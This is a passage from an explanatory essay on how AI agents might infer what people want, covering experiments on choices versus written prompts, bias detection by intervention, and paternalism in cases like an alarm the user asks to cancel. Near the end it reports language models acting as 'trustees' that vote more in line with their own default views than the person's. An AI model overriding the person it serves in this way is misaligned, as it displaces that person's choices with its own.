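The second test is closer to a lunch agent's job. A model saw which of several sets of objects a person had picked and inferred how much the person liked each object. Across 47 cases, GPT-4o's inferences had a correlation of 0.97 with people's inferences from the same choices and 0.95 with those of a model of rational choice. Psychologists had already found that people tend to interpret one another's choices as rational, even though people are not fully rational, and GPT-4o has evidently learned to do the same.

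So the models do appear to contain the assumptions that people use to interpret each other, which is roughly what Armstrong and Mindermann said was missing. But these assumptions can also mislead an assistant. If it took people to be more rational than they are, it would see the man buy doughnuts and conclude that he wants them. People can draw other conclusions when the situation gives them a clue, as when Evans and colleagues' participants said that Alice had given in to temptation. A choice between sets of objects offers no such clue, so the test does not show whether GPT-4o would have noticed one.

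The models that Liu and colleagues tested are also more than two years old. Newer evidence is less direct. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) reported that larger and more advanced language models give more human-like answers in tasks about preferences, but often give rational answers in tasks about beliefs. How a model chooses for itself may differ from what it assumes about others. Horter and colleagues did use a language model to judge people's mistakes, but on questions that had correct answers. None of these studies asked a recent model about a case like Carla's, where people agree on the facts and dispute only whether she made a mistake.

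### Can a system find out by intervening?

A lunch agent can change what happens to someone and see how she responds, instead of only watching her. In *From Observation to Intervention*, Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) studied when this reveals a bias that watching alone cannot.

In their model, a simulated user repeatedly picks one of several options, such as restaurants, without knowing how often each is good. She learns from experience and mostly picks whatever looks best so far, trying the others now and then. An observer sees which option she picks but not whether it turned out well. The observer wants to know whether she perceives the results accurately.

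Suppose a restaurant serves a good meal 50% of the time, and a diner mistakes 40% of its bad meals for good ones. She will judge 70% of its meals to be good (0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.7). An accurate diner at a restaurant that serves good meals 70% of the time would have the same experiences and make the same choices. Biechy and colleagues prove that if the first diner's error rate is fixed, there is always another set of restaurants in which an accurate diner would behave identically, however long the observer watches. In their simulations, standard classifiers given up to 800 choices per user identified the biased users 50% of the time, no better than chance. An observer who could see the quality of the meals did learn who was biased, so an agent with access to reliable reviews might not face this problem.

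Biechy and colleagues also modelled confirmation bias, in which people discount evidence against what they already believe. In one version, a user who is 90% sure of a good meal recognises a bad one only 1% of the time. She can get stuck with a poor restaurant permanently, because nearly every bad meal there seems fine to her. After 1,000 choices, such users had lost 17 times as much as accurate ones. The researchers do not know whether an observer could detect this bias from behaviour alone.

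Intervention does detect it. The observer makes the user's favourite option fail several times in a row. An accurate user gives up on it, while a user with strong confirmation bias hardly notices and keeps going back. The table gives the results of two versions of the test, each run until the two types of user behaved differently enough for an observer to classify about 95% of them correctly, given equal numbers of each:

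| Version of the test | Rounds needed | Failures that an accurate user suffers |
|---|---|---|
| Observer also decides what she picks | 16 | 16.1 |
| She picks freely | 27 | 9.6 |

The bias in this simulation was extreme. By the researchers' formula, a biased user would at first recognise fewer than one failure in 3,000. The test also worked for considerably weaker biases, but below a certain strength it had not separated the two types after 600 rounds. The test can fail completely when the error rate is fixed. For example, a user who never mistakes a bad meal for a good one but overlooks some good ones will notice every forced failure, just as an accurate user would.

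Biechy and colleagues also used a language model as the observer. At its best, it ranked a biased user as more suspicious than an accurate one 92% of the time. It was less accurate at classifying individual users as biased or not, because its scores were poorly calibrated.

They don't recommend deploying this. Sixteen failures in a row would drive most customers away, and they say systems should never fabricate outcomes. They suggest testing only people who have consented, with low stakes and evidence that can be checked. For example, an agent could show the man a month of honest reviews of the doughnut shop instead of arranging for sixteen stale doughnuts.

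The result is also consistent with Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, which holds even for an observer who knows a person's complete policy, including what she would do after sixteen stale doughnuts. Intervention helps an observer who has seen only part of the policy and has already narrowed the possible explanations to two. Biechy and colleagues assume that all users want good results and differ only in how they perceive them. A real customer who keeps returning to a bad restaurant may have confirmation bias, or she may be fond of the owner, and an observer could not tell which from further bad meals.

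## Do people convey their preferences better by telling or by choosing?

A developer who assumes that people mostly mean what they say can ask the office worker to describe her tastes instead of inferring them from her lunch orders. She can be as precise as she likes, while twenty orders would be consistent with many different tastes. But she will probably leave things out. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) describe a traveller who tells an agent to buy the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington. The agent may book a non-refundable ticket with an extremely long layover, which the traveller never thought to rule out.

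### Thirteen choices and a prompt

Ellis and Huang compared the two approaches in an online experiment with American adults. Each person went through four steps:

1. She chose between two lotteries 13 times. The screen showed each lottery's average payment, how much the payment varied, the lowest and highest payments, and the chance of the highest.
2. She wrote a prompt, meaning instructions for an AI agent that would choose between similar lotteries for her. She could look back at her choices while she wrote, and had to spend at least a minute on it.
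3. She decided whether to give an agent her choices or her prompt.
4. She chose between 13 new pairs of lotteries. She did not know that the researchers would use these choices to test the agents.

The researchers set up two agents for each person, both running Claude Opus 4.5, a leading language model at the time. They gave the choice agent her first 13 choices and the prompt agent her prompt. Each agent then predicted her 13 new choices. Her bonus depended on one lottery drawn at random from those she or an agent had picked, so a careless prompt could reduce it. The analysis covers 267 people, excluding six whose prompts were useless (one wrote only "select A") and 23 who had pasted text into theirs, since an AI might have written it.

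Here is how often an agent predicted the new choices correctly:

| What the agent knew about the person | Correct predictions | Out of 13 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 65% | 8.5 |
| Her prompt | 71% | 9.2 |
| A description that Claude wrote from her choices | 73% | 9.5 |
| Her 13 choices | 74% | 9.6 |

The choice agent's advantage over the prompt agent is statistically significant but amounts to less than half a question out of 13. Even an agent that knew nothing about the person scored well above the 50% expected from guessing, because it could rely on what people generally choose.

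The choice agent scored higher than the prompt agent on all three kinds of question in the experiment. On easy questions, such as those where one lottery was plainly better, the choice agent scored 99% and the prompt agent 95%. On hard questions, the choice agent scored 70% or just below and the prompt agent 66%. Both agents scored about the same as they did on hard questions when the questions were designed to reveal Allais-type choices, the inconsistencies about risk described earlier.

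With two choices from the hard or Allais-type questions, the agent did as well as it did with a prompt. With two from the easy questions, it reached only 68%, probably because nearly everyone answers those the same way. Similarly, a lunch agent would learn more from the office worker's choice between two meals they liked about equally than from a choice where one meal was clearly worse.

Predicting the new choices this accurately did not require a language model. Ellis and Huang also fitted a standard economic model to each person's first 13 choices. It has a parameter for how much the person dislikes risk, and it includes random error much like that in the softmax rule. This model predicted 75% of the new choices, statistically indistinguishable from the agent's 74%.

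A few past choices also helped a language model predict individual customers' choices in *Agentic Economic Modeling* (2025). Its predictions matched the customers' actual choices 42.4% of the time with only basic profile information and 51.6% of the time with a summary of four earlier choices.

### Why the prompts did worse

Ellis and Huang think people struggled to put their preferences into words. To test this, they gave Claude each person's first 13 choices and the instructions the person had received, and asked it to write the prompt. An agent that used Claude's prompt did significantly better than one that used the person's own, and about as well as the choice agent. Claude's prompts averaged 1,546 characters, compared with 239 for people's. People wrote "highest" and "chance" much more often, while Claude wrote "expected" and "value".

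So a written description can hold as much useful information as the choices. But Claude wrote its descriptions from the choices, so they only express revealed preferences in words. They don't show that a person who wrote better could have conveyed anything her choices left out.

Ellis and Huang also report that the two agents' scores were closer for people whose prompts resembled Claude's. This is weak evidence, since the resemblance explains only about 1% of the variation in the gap between scores, and the relationship is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

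Repeating the analysis with GPT-5.4 gave similar main results. GPT reached 71% with its own descriptions, no better than with people's, and 74% with Claude's. The quality of the description seems to have mattered more than which model read it.

In *Agentic Interactions* (2026), Imas, Lee and Misra studied how well people instruct agents when everyone wants the same thing. Participants wrote instructions for agents that would bargain over a used Toyota. Without a deal, the seller could trade the car in for $18,000 and the buyer could pay a dealer $22,000, so each agent's goal was to get as much of the $4,000 difference as possible. Participants wrote instructions for both roles and could simulate as many negotiations as they liked before submitting.

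Results varied at least as much when agents bargained for people as when people bargained for themselves. Personal characteristics such as gender and personality explained about 17% of the variation, although the agents had no information about who had instructed them. Imas and colleagues call the ability to get an agent to pursue one's objective "machine fluency", and warn that it could become a new source of inequality. Some of the variation probably comes from bargaining skill, though, because people who know how to bargain will write better instructions, however well they communicate with machines.

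In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), instructions had much less effect. Claude interviewed 69 of the company's employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, and agents then traded their belongings without consulting them. Sellers who had asked for aggressive bargaining did not get significantly higher prices once the analysis allowed for their higher asking prices, and buyers who had asked for it did not pay less. The trades were between colleagues and the median price was $12, so there may have been little to gain from bargaining hard. The interview may also have evened out differences in how well people write.

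### Whose choices say more than their prompts?

People varied widely around the three-point average gap in accuracy between the agents in Ellis and Huang's experiment. The choice agent was more accurate for 46% of them and the prompt agent for 28%, while the two tied for the rest. The gap was smaller among people who were more patient or more comfortable with AI, perhaps because they were more able or willing to write a useful prompt.

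It was larger among people who made more Allais-type choices. The first 13 questions gave each person four opportunities to show such a pattern, and three-quarters of people showed at least one. Each additional pattern went with a fall of 4.1 percentage points in the prompt agent's accuracy and 2.6 in the choice agent's. The fitted averages are:

| Allais-type patterns | Prompt agent | Choice agent | Gap |
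|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77.1% | 78.1% | 1.0 |
| 1 | 73.0% | 75.5% | 2.5 |
| 2 | 68.9% | 72.9% | 4.0 |
| 3 | 64.8% | 70.3% | 5.5 |
| 4 | 60.7% | 67.7% | 7.0 |

The one-point gap for people with no such patterns is not statistically significant. Ellis and Huang suggest that people with more of these patterns have preferences that take longer to describe. Someone who maximises expected utility only has to convey how much each sum of money is worth to her. Someone who gives extra weight to certainty has to explain that too. She may not have noticed that she does it, but her choices reflect it either way.

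### Can people tell which agent represents them?

Among people whose two agents differed in accuracy, 56% picked the more accurate one in the third step, which is not significantly different from the 50% expected by chance. When people were later asked to guess each agent's score, 82% expected the agent they had picked to do at least as well as the other. But those who picked the prompt agent thought it was more accurate, when on average it was less accurate, and those who picked the choice agent greatly overestimated its lead.

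Always picking the choice agent would have been right for 62% of the same people. But even someone with perfect insight would not have scored 100%, because with only 13 test questions, a single lucky guess can decide which agent scores higher. The 56% therefore probably somewhat understates how well people judge agents.

*Project Deal* supports the same conclusion, in a case where people did not cause the difference in quality. In some runs of the market, chance decided whether Claude Opus 4.5 or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 represented each person. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. Yet people rated the two models' deals as almost exactly equally fair. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, a split that could easily arise by chance. Some of the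 11 may have judged correctly, since people may care more about which items they get than about a few dollars.

People may find it harder to judge an agent they helped build. In *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents*, Fell (2026) worked with 12 people in Britain on agents meant to answer questions about household energy as each person would. A language model drafted a description of each person from a survey. In an interview of about an hour, the person corrected the draft, answered three test questions and compared the agent's answers with their own. If the answers differed too much, Fell's system updated the description and tried again.

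Fell then put new questions to the people and the agents separately. At the end of that survey, 10 of the 12 people strongly agreed that their agent represented their preferences well, but they had not seen how it answered the new questions. Some agents took the same side as their person on every question and others on hardly any. The agents gave strong opinions more often than the people did and never answered "neither", which people sometimes did. They also resembled one another more than the people did. Asked about slowing electric car charging at times of low renewable generation, every agent that took the opposite side from its person was in favour. The people who objected worried about needing the car urgently, which the interviews had not covered.

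Fell calls the process an "overtrust engine" and suggests several reasons why people trusted the agent too much. They had seen only a few tests, most of which ended well because the interview let them fix the failures. They had put work into the agent and wanted it to succeed. They may also have taken flattering generalities as personal, as people do with horoscopes. Some preferred the agent's answer to their own, and a few changed their minds to match it.

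With only 12 participants and one language model, the study can't show how common this is. People's later answers were also an imperfect standard. In the interview, one person opposed cheaper energy tariffs for struggling households, so the agent opposed a proposal that included them, but by then the person was neutral. The agents' shared leanings are harder to explain by changes of mind, and no participant could have noticed these leanings from a single agent.

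### When a good match is a bad choice

Ellis and Huang count a prediction as correct if it matches what the person chose. This is a serious limitation for delegation, because an agent scores better by reproducing someone's biases than by correcting them.

The office worker ordered chicken on 14 days out of 20. Suppose she writes "no fried food" and the prompt agent therefore sends salad every day. It would match 30% of her orders, while a choice agent that sent chicken every day would match 70%. The choice agent scores much higher on Ellis and Huang's measure, even if she would rather have had salad all along.

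The lotteries involved no such temptation, so matching people's choices is a more reasonable standard there. But people made both sets of choices in one sitting under similar conditions, so a bias that affected the first set probably affected the second. The choice agent's lead was largest among people who made the most Allais-type choices. The agent served these people well if those choices express what they want. If the choices are mistakes, though, the agent learned them, and a prompt to "go for the higher average payment" might have led to better decisions while predicting fewer of their actual choices.

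Ellis and Huang leave for future research the cases where people's words and choices differ because of present bias (the pull of immediate rewards) or because people say what sounds respectable. They note that a person's true preferences may be unclear in such cases. Their result is good evidence that choices communicate a person's habits of choosing slightly better than a short prompt does. It gives no reason to prefer her noon orders to her stated plans, because that depends on whether her present or her long-run wishes should count.

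### Errors in what people say

People's statements about their preferences can mislead an agent, just as their choices can. Some statements leave things out, like the layover, and others are wrong because people don't know what drives their choices.

Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026), in *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, showed 50 people pairs of emails and asked which one they would rather have an AI draft. The emails varied in urgency, the effort needed to write them, the importance of the sender and whether they were routine. People mostly chose help with emails that took effort, and urgency had no overall effect. But when they ranked the four factors afterwards, they put urgency first. Weighting the factors by these rankings predicted 57.7% of choices, compared with 58.9% for equal weights and 61.3% for weights taken from behaviour.

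Lai and colleagues call this a complete inversion of people's preferences, which is too strong because effort's average rank of 2.18 was barely behind urgency's 2.06. But people do seem to exaggerate the role of urgency in hindsight. They mentioned time pressure in 20% of the reasons they gave while choosing and in 66% of their reflections afterwards.

People also describe themselves in terms too general for an agent to use. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, analysed data on 1,396 people who had said how much they valued qualities such as factual accuracy and creativity in AI answers, then rated more than 29,000 answers. People who prioritised a quality gave higher ratings to answers from models that other users considered strong in it. But they did not favour answers that scored higher on text-based measures of that quality, and their priorities did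 not predict how much they cared about length.

Specific requests were more informative than general statements. People who had asked for shorter answers, even in an earlier conversation, gave length less weight in their later ratings, and people who had asked for longer answers gave it more. "No fried food on weekdays" is therefore probably more useful to an AI agent that chooses lunch than "I care about my health".

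Even so, information about the individual improved predictions in that study by at most 0.13 percentage points, while a better model of what people like in general improved them by 1.11. Chen and colleagues had a median of only six conversations per person, so a longer record might help more.

People also adjust their answers towards what they think they ought to want. *Alignment Revisited* (2025), which applies the economic distinction between stated and revealed preferences to language models, describes stated preferences as tending to reflect ideals, intentions or socially desirable answers. An agent may be right to follow a person's ideals, but not if she holds them only when asked.

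### Using words and choices together

Words and choices tend to fail in different ways, which is a reason to use both. *Show or Tell?* (2020) compared people who taught a task by demonstrating it with people who explained it. Demonstrations were more reliable when teacher and learner could not see the same things, but the learner had to infer the reason for each action. Explanations were more precise when they worked, but many teachers named the most valuable objects immediately and identified the worthless ones only later or not at all. Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2023), in *Show or tell?*, later examined when language teaches better than demonstration.

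An agent given both kinds of evidence needs a way to resolve conflicts between them. In Ellis and Huang's experiment, the Claude agent given choices and the one given a prompt disagreed on 25% of predictions. Each question had only two options, so exactly one agent was right in each disagreement. The choice agent finished three percentage points ahead overall, so it must have been right in about 56% of the disagreements. Yet when Claude received both the choices and the prompt, its prediction matched the prompt agent's in 67% of these cases. For GPT-5.4, whose agents disagreed on 28% of predictions, the figure was 49%. Ellis and Huang attribute the difference to how Anthropic and OpenAI train their models, which is plausible, but they did not test it.

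If Claude had favoured the prompt at that rate regardless of which source was right, it would have predicted about 72% of choices, fewer than from the record of choices alone. If it had always favoured the correct source, it would have predicted about 85%. Adding a prompt to a record of choices could therefore make an agent's predictions much better or slightly worse, depending on how it weighs the two.

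A smoker's statements can help show whether she wants to quit when her purchases don't. Suppose an agent knows that a woman buys cigarettes every day, and starts with even odds that she is content to smoke or wants to quit but can't. Daily purchases are about equally likely in both cases, so they don't change those odds. If she then says she wants to quit, and 80% of people who want to quit would say so compared with 20% of contented smokers, the probability that she wants to quit rises from 50% to 80%.

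The strength of her statement as evidence depends on who hears it. If she said it to her doctor, and 60% of contented smokers would tell a doctor the same thing, the probability that she wants to quit rises only to 57%. A choice that requires some sacrifice can make up for this. Suppose people who want to quit are ten times as likely as contented smokers to buy nicotine patches. If she then buys some, the probability rises to 93%. The limits that people in the screen-time experiment set on their own phones are similar evidence.

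All of these percentages are invented, and a real agent would need a source for them. Assuming that contented smokers seldom claim to want to quit is a normative assumption, and Armstrong and Mindermann showed that no record of behaviour can supply assumptions of this kind.

A smoker's purchases are still useful to an AI agent once it accepts that she wants to quit. They may show that she buys cigarettes on the way home from work and hardly ever at weekends, which she might not have thought to mention. The agent could then suggest another route home on weekdays. If she hadn't said she wanted to quit, it might have used the same pattern to have a packet waiting for her at the station.

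## Who decides what a person really wants?

If an AI agent believes a smoker who says she wants to quit but keeps buying cigarettes, it gives her words more weight than her behaviour. That rule doesn't help when her words conflict with each other. Suppose Nadia asks her AI assistant on Monday evening to wake her at six the next morning. When it does, she asks it to let her sleep until seven. She means both requests. The assistant could not work out which one to follow from a longer record of her mornings, because behaviour alone cannot show which choices are mistakes.

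Economists, philosophers and AI researchers have proposed four main ways to decide what a person really wants. The assistant could look for consistent preferences beneath Nadia's mistakes, rank options only where her choices never conflict, favour what she wants on reflection, or follow standards for good assistants instead of her preferences.

### Removing the mistakes

Many behavioural economists treat inconsistent choices as the result of consistent preferences distorted by errors, so removing the errors should reveal the preferences. The philosopher Daniel Hausman calls this preference purification. For Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler, who popularised the idea of nudging people towards better choices, it means asking what people would choose with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control.

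Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden describe a medical version in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (2016). A doctor has to treat an unconscious patient whose earlier survey answers about risky treatments are inconsistent. One proposal is to fit the answers with a model that includes two biases, a distorted sense of probability and an extra dislike of losses. The doctor then removes both biases and chooses the treatment the model ranks highest. An assistant could do the same for Nadia by estimating how steeply she discounts the future and then leaving the discounting out, in which case it would probably wake her.

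Infante and colleagues object that removing every error may not leave a complete set of preferences. They imagine Joe, who takes either cake or fruit from a cafeteria counter, depending on which is displayed more prominently. They then suppose he has Einstein's intelligence, a supercomputer's memory and Gandhi's self-control. He knows exactly how much healthier the fruit is and how much he would enjoy the cake, but there may be no correct way to weigh health against enjoyment. If there isn't, he makes no error of reasoning by taking whichever is more prominent, so his choice still depends on the display even after every error is removed.

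Even when an inconsistency looks like an error, it may be unclear which choice is wrong. In an experiment that Infante and colleagues discuss, students who had received a coffee mug wanted a median of $7.12 to sell it. Students who could choose between a mug and money valued the mug at $3.12. Owning a mug seems a poor reason to value it more than twice as highly, but that doesn't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 too low.

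The statistician Leonard Savage gave the usual inconsistent answers to Allais's questions about risk. After redescribing all the gambles as draws from the same hundred lottery tickets, he changed one answer and said he had corrected an error. Infante and colleagues reply that he had only found a third version of the question, in which he trusted his inclinations more. Other reflections might have led him to change the other answer instead.

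They conclude that purification assumes an "inner rational agent", a perfectly consistent chooser trapped inside a psychological shell. Psychologists can explain the shell, which includes limited attention and weak self-control, but they have no theory of how the agent inside would form consistent preferences. We can't assume that the slow, deliberate system in two-system theories of the mind has a full set of preferences of its own, because it evolved later than the fast system and may mainly support it. This is a problem for the models of dieters and social media users described earlier, which assume that the deliberate self does have such preferences. Infante and colleagues think these models may be reasonable for a drug user who repeatedly tries and fails to quit, but they are more doubtful about applying them to everyday inconsistencies, so by their standard purification would suit the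 smoker better than Nadia.

Defenders of purification can reply that they don't need an inner agent. Hausman considers someone who cares about her health, sometimes binges on sugar and regrets it immediately. We can say that if she were rational she would choose fruit, without describing any mechanism in her head that prefers fruit. In *On the Econ within*, Infante and colleagues acknowledge that Hausman does not fully endorse the approach they attack. *The Econ within or the Econ above* develops a similar defence using structural rationality, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together, not how she formed them. On this account, her purified preferences are the ones she would have if her attitudes fit together.

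This reply answers the objection from psychology, but Joe's case remains a problem because there may be more than one way to make a person's attitudes consistent. Nadia could become consistent by getting up at six or by giving up on early mornings. If she has an exam at nine, dreads missing it and has regretted every lie-in this month, nearly every consistent version of her would get up. But purification gives no clear answer if she only thought on Monday that an early start might be nice.

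Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are clearly mistakes, such as paying more than necessary for identical electricity because the tariffs are confusing. They also do not object to a professional adjusting a client's inconsistent choices to fit a model, provided she does not claim to have discovered what the client really wanted. They call this regularisation, and compare it to an economist having to give everyone one home address on a map, although some people have two. An assistant could use a utility function for Nadia in the same way. It would still have to choose between six and seven, but its developers could not defend the choice by saying that she really wanted to get up.

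### Ranking only where choices agree

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, avoid hidden preferences altogether. They treat choices as a guide to someone's welfare because they are her choices, whether or not they reflect anything deeper. Their rule is that option *x* is better for her than option *y* if she never chooses *y* when *x* is available:

$$x\,P^*\,y \iff y\notin C(X,d)\ \text{ for every } (X,d)\in G \text{ with } x,y\in X$$

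Here *X* is the set of options, and *d* is a feature of the situation that may affect her choice but should not affect the evaluation, such as when she chooses or which option is the default. *C*(*X*, *d*) contains the options she is willing to choose in that situation. *G* is the set of situations that count as evidence.

Suppose Nadia could also sleep until noon, but never would on a working day:

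| Options | Choice on Monday evening | Choice at six on Tuesday | Ranking under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six or noon | Six | Six | Six is better |
| Seven or noon | Seven | Seven | Seven is better |
| Six or seven | Six | Seven | None |

The assistant should therefore not let her sleep until noon, but the rule doesn't settle the question she raised. Bernheim and Rangel discuss the same kind of conflict. Some people would trust the earlier choice because she made it away from temptation, while others would trust the later one on the grounds that people appreciate a reward properly only in the moment and overthink it from a distance. Bernheim and Rangel say that patterns of choice cannot resolve this, so they keep both choices as evidence and accept the ambiguity.

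Calling "seven, chosen in the evening" and "seven, chosen at six" different options would make Nadia's choices consistent, but those choices could no longer guide the assistant once she delegates the decision. The options would then be "six, chosen by the assistant" and "seven, chosen by the assistant", and she has never chosen between those.

The rule never produces a circle in which *a* is better than *b*, *b* better than *c*, and *c* better than *a*. If she chose an option from a menu in a situation that counts as evidence, the rule never ranks another option on that menu above it. Bernheim and Rangel prove that, of all the rules with this second property, theirs ranks the most options.

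The more inconsistent a person is, the more the rule leaves undecided. Suppose a person has only two valuations of a mug, $3.12 when choosing between it and money and $7.12 when selling it. The rule ranks any sum above $7.12 as better than the mug and any sum below $3.12 as worse, but it does not rank sums in the $4 range between them against the mug. As the two valuations get closer, that range shrinks and the rule approaches ordinary revealed preference. The rule therefore settles the most for people whose inconsistency causes the fewest problems.

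#### Discarding suspect choices

Bernheim and Rangel allow an observer to narrow down what a person wants by discarding choices she made while misunderstanding her options. They give the example of American visitors to Britain who step into the road after looking only to the left. The visitors know that traffic comes from the right but fail to attend to it, so nobody should infer that they want to be hit. Bernheim and Rangel define a mistake as a choice that a person made under such a misunderstanding and that contradicts her better-informed choices.

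Nadia may be half asleep at six and think it is Saturday. If so, the assistant can disregard her request, leaving only her evening choice. It can easily check by telling her that it is Tuesday and that her train leaves at ten past seven. If she gets up, there was no real conflict between her two choices. If she understands and still wants to sleep, Bernheim and Rangel's definition gives no reason to call her request a mistake.

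### Siding with the planning self

Someone who thinks Nadia should get up even then may believe that the self who plans has more authority than the self who acts. Economists often build this into a simplified version of hyperbolic discounting, in which a person multiplies everything after the present moment by a factor β. Suppose getting up costs Nadia 5 in effort at six and brings benefits worth 8 later in the day. If β is 0.5 and there is no other discounting, she evaluates getting up as follows:

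$$\text{Monday evening: } 0.5\,(8-5)=1.5 \qquad\qquad \text{Tuesday at six: } 0.5\times 8-5=-1$$

She therefore asks for the alarm in the evening and rejects it in the morning. She would do the same for any benefit worth between 5 and 10. Bernheim and Rangel say economists usually apply two standards to this model. One, the "long-run criterion", leaves out β. Getting up then has a value of 3, so by this standard the assistant should wake her. The other counts a change as an improvement only if it is better from every point in time, so it doesn't settle whether the assistant should wake her.

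Leaving out β means deciding that the pull of the present is a bias. The usual justification is that Nadia sees the whole day more clearly on Monday evening, when she isn't comparing it with a warm bed. But she also isn't tired then and doesn't have to get up, so she could underestimate how hard getting up will be just as easily as she overestimates it at six. Hunger affected even the snacks that Read and van Leeuwen's participants chose in advance, so choosing early doesn't guarantee good judgement.

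Bernheim and Rangel found a more technical reason to favour the planner. They asked how someone should spread her spending over her life, and considered only choices in which she commits to an entire plan at once. The best plans were exactly the ones that look best to her at the start. This is because her later selves can't choose what happened earlier, so there is no evidence of how they would rank whole plans. The result doesn't show that her first self is wiser, and it doesn't help Nadia's assistant, because both hours are still available when Nadia wakes up, and her choice at six is as much evidence as her choice on Monday.

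#### Preferences about preferences

The planner's authority might instead come from Nadia's preferences about her own preferences. Smokers who want to quit often wish they did not want cigarettes, and Nadia may wish she did not want the extra hour. This standard is attractive because it comes from Nadia's own view of which desires should guide her, so an outsider does not have to impose one.

But she has to form that view at some particular time. Bernheim and Rangel consider letting people settle conflicts by choosing between their own choices. If Nadia decides in advance which request should count, she does so before she is lying in a warm bed, and the original question was whether people choose better in advance. She could also make a further choice about whether that decision should count, and so on without end. Asking her at noon on Tuesday has a similar problem. She may be glad she got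 up, but by then the effort is over and only the benefits remain.

Preferences about preferences can also be bad for the person who has them. Someone whose parents treated rest as laziness might wish she never wanted to sleep late, even when she is exhausted. If the assistant always enforced that wish, it would put what her parents taught her ahead of her health.

Agreement between many standpoints is better evidence. If Nadia favours early starts when she considers the question in the evening, at noon, on holiday and after a good night's sleep, her request at six looks like an exception. Bernheim and Rangel suggest that an observer might ignore isolated anomalies in otherwise coherent behaviour. They can't say in general how much behaviour is needed to establish coherence, since any single choice is coherent on its own.

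Another argument for following the evening request doesn't depend on which self is wiser. People set alarms because they expect to want to stay in bed. If Nadia asked the assistant to wake her for that reason, her reluctance at six is the problem she wanted it to help with. This argument is fairly strong if she said on Monday that it should ignore her protests. It is much weaker if she only mentioned a time, because most people who set an alarm expect to be able to turn it off.

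### Following the standards of a good assistant

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024), this kind of question about what an assistant is for replaces the search for true preferences. The paper criticises four assumptions that it calls "preferentist":

1. People act roughly as though they were maximising a utility function.
2. Rational agents, including AI systems, maximise expected utility.
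3. A system that serves one person should satisfy her preferences as far as possible.
4. A system that serves many people should satisfy their combined preferences.

Against the first, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people construct preferences from reasons and values, and that some values may have no common scale. Nadia may value both rest and ambition without having a rate at which she would exchange one for the other. In that case there is nothing at six for the assistant to infer. Against the third, they say it is unclear what satisfying someone's preferences means once those preferences change or conflict across contexts. (Preferences can also change because of the system itself, which raises separate problems.)

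"Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment" proposes that AI systems follow standards suited to their roles, which everyone with a stake in the system should negotiate and agree on. A system with a narrow job would follow criteria for doing that job well, while a general assistant would follow the ideal of a good assistant. Learning a utility function would still suit narrow tasks in which people are willing to weigh everything on one scale.

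A hotel receptionist given Nadia's two requests would ring at six, perhaps mention that she had said something about a train, and ring again at seven. He could do this well without knowing which request expressed her real preference, and so could an AI assistant.

But people expect different things from different roles. A personal trainer who let Nadia sleep until seven would be doing a worse job than a receptionist who did the same. The assistant therefore needs to know which role it has, and if Nadia chose the role, the standards it follows still depend partly on her preferences. Someone also has to write those standards. OpenAI wrote its own, the Model Spec, and could have written it differently. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that such standards are often contested, and offer their paper as a research agenda rather than a decisive argument. Their approach doesn't remove the disagreement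 about Nadia, but it lets people argue about it openly and in advance, which seems better than letting a developer's assumption about β settle it.

### Paternalism

Interfering with someone's choices for her own good is paternalistic, and an alarm that keeps ringing after Nadia has told it to stop seems to do that. Purification makes the interference look milder, because the assistant can claim to follow her own judgement with the mistakes removed. Infante and colleagues compare this with a parent who limits a two-year-old's chocolate. The parent openly overrules the child, who is not making a mistake, since the chocolate really is delicious. If Nadia's wish to sleep is also a real desire for something pleasant, an assistant that calls it an error is overruling her too, but less openly.

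Sunstein and Thaler argue that some paternalism is unavoidable. Someone has to decide whether cake or fruit goes at the front of the counter, and the customers have no settled preference to guide that choice. The assistant's designers likewise have to decide whether Nadia can cancel the alarm with one word or has to get up and press a button. Hausman and the philosopher Brynn Welch distinguish such arrangements from rational persuasion, which leaves people in control of their own evaluations. Telling Nadia about her train is persuasion, but hiding the cancel button is not, because it works whether or not she has a good reason to stay in bed.

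Thoma (2020) asks how economists can avoid paternalism when people's choices depend on context in this way. One of Sugden's answers is to think of public officials as agents employed by citizens, rather than imagining a benevolent planner. People who know their choices are inconsistent might still want their agents to respect those choices. This seems even more plausible for Nadia, who can dismiss her assistant more easily than her government. But she might prefer an assistant that sometimes opposes her choices, and respecting her as an employer would then mean letting her have one.

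Bernheim and Rangel allow more paternalism when nearly all of someone's choices are suspect, as with young children or people with severe dementia. In those cases, they suggest using the choices of similar people who can process the relevant information. A healthy adult who is sleepy for ten minutes a day makes far fewer suspect choices.

### Language models as delegates and trustees

Political theorists have long debated a similar question about elected representatives. A delegate votes as her constituents would, while a trustee votes for what she judges best. Edmund Burke defended trustees in 1774, when he told the electors of Bristol that a representative owed them his judgement as well as his hard work. In *From Delegates to Trustees*, Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested language models in each role.

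GPT-4o first wrote biographies of 100 imaginary Americans. The researchers then had four models vote on policies on behalf of each person:

- **As a delegate**, the model predicted how the person would vote.
- **As a trustee**, the model scored how well a yes vote and a no vote would serve the person, from 0 to 100, over different periods. In one version it gave a short-term and a long-term score, and in another it scored six consecutive five-year periods. The researchers combined the scores and counted a vote for the option with the higher total.

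By changing how much the long term counted, they could change the trustee's vote. Suppose a yes vote scores 40 in the short term and 80 in the long term, and a no vote scores 60 and 50. With equal weights, yes wins by 60 to 55. If the short term gets 80% of the weight, no wins by 58 to 48. (These scores are invented.)

Some of the policies were contested, such as more immigration or a higher minimum wage. Others concerned five topics on which experts mostly agree: carbon emissions, genetically modified food, free trade, fluoride in water and vaccination. The researchers also asked each model whether it would support each policy, without giving it a biography, and called the answer its default. The table shows how often votes on contested policies matched the model's default:

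| Model | Delegate | Trustee that gives most weight to the long term |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 57% | 72% |
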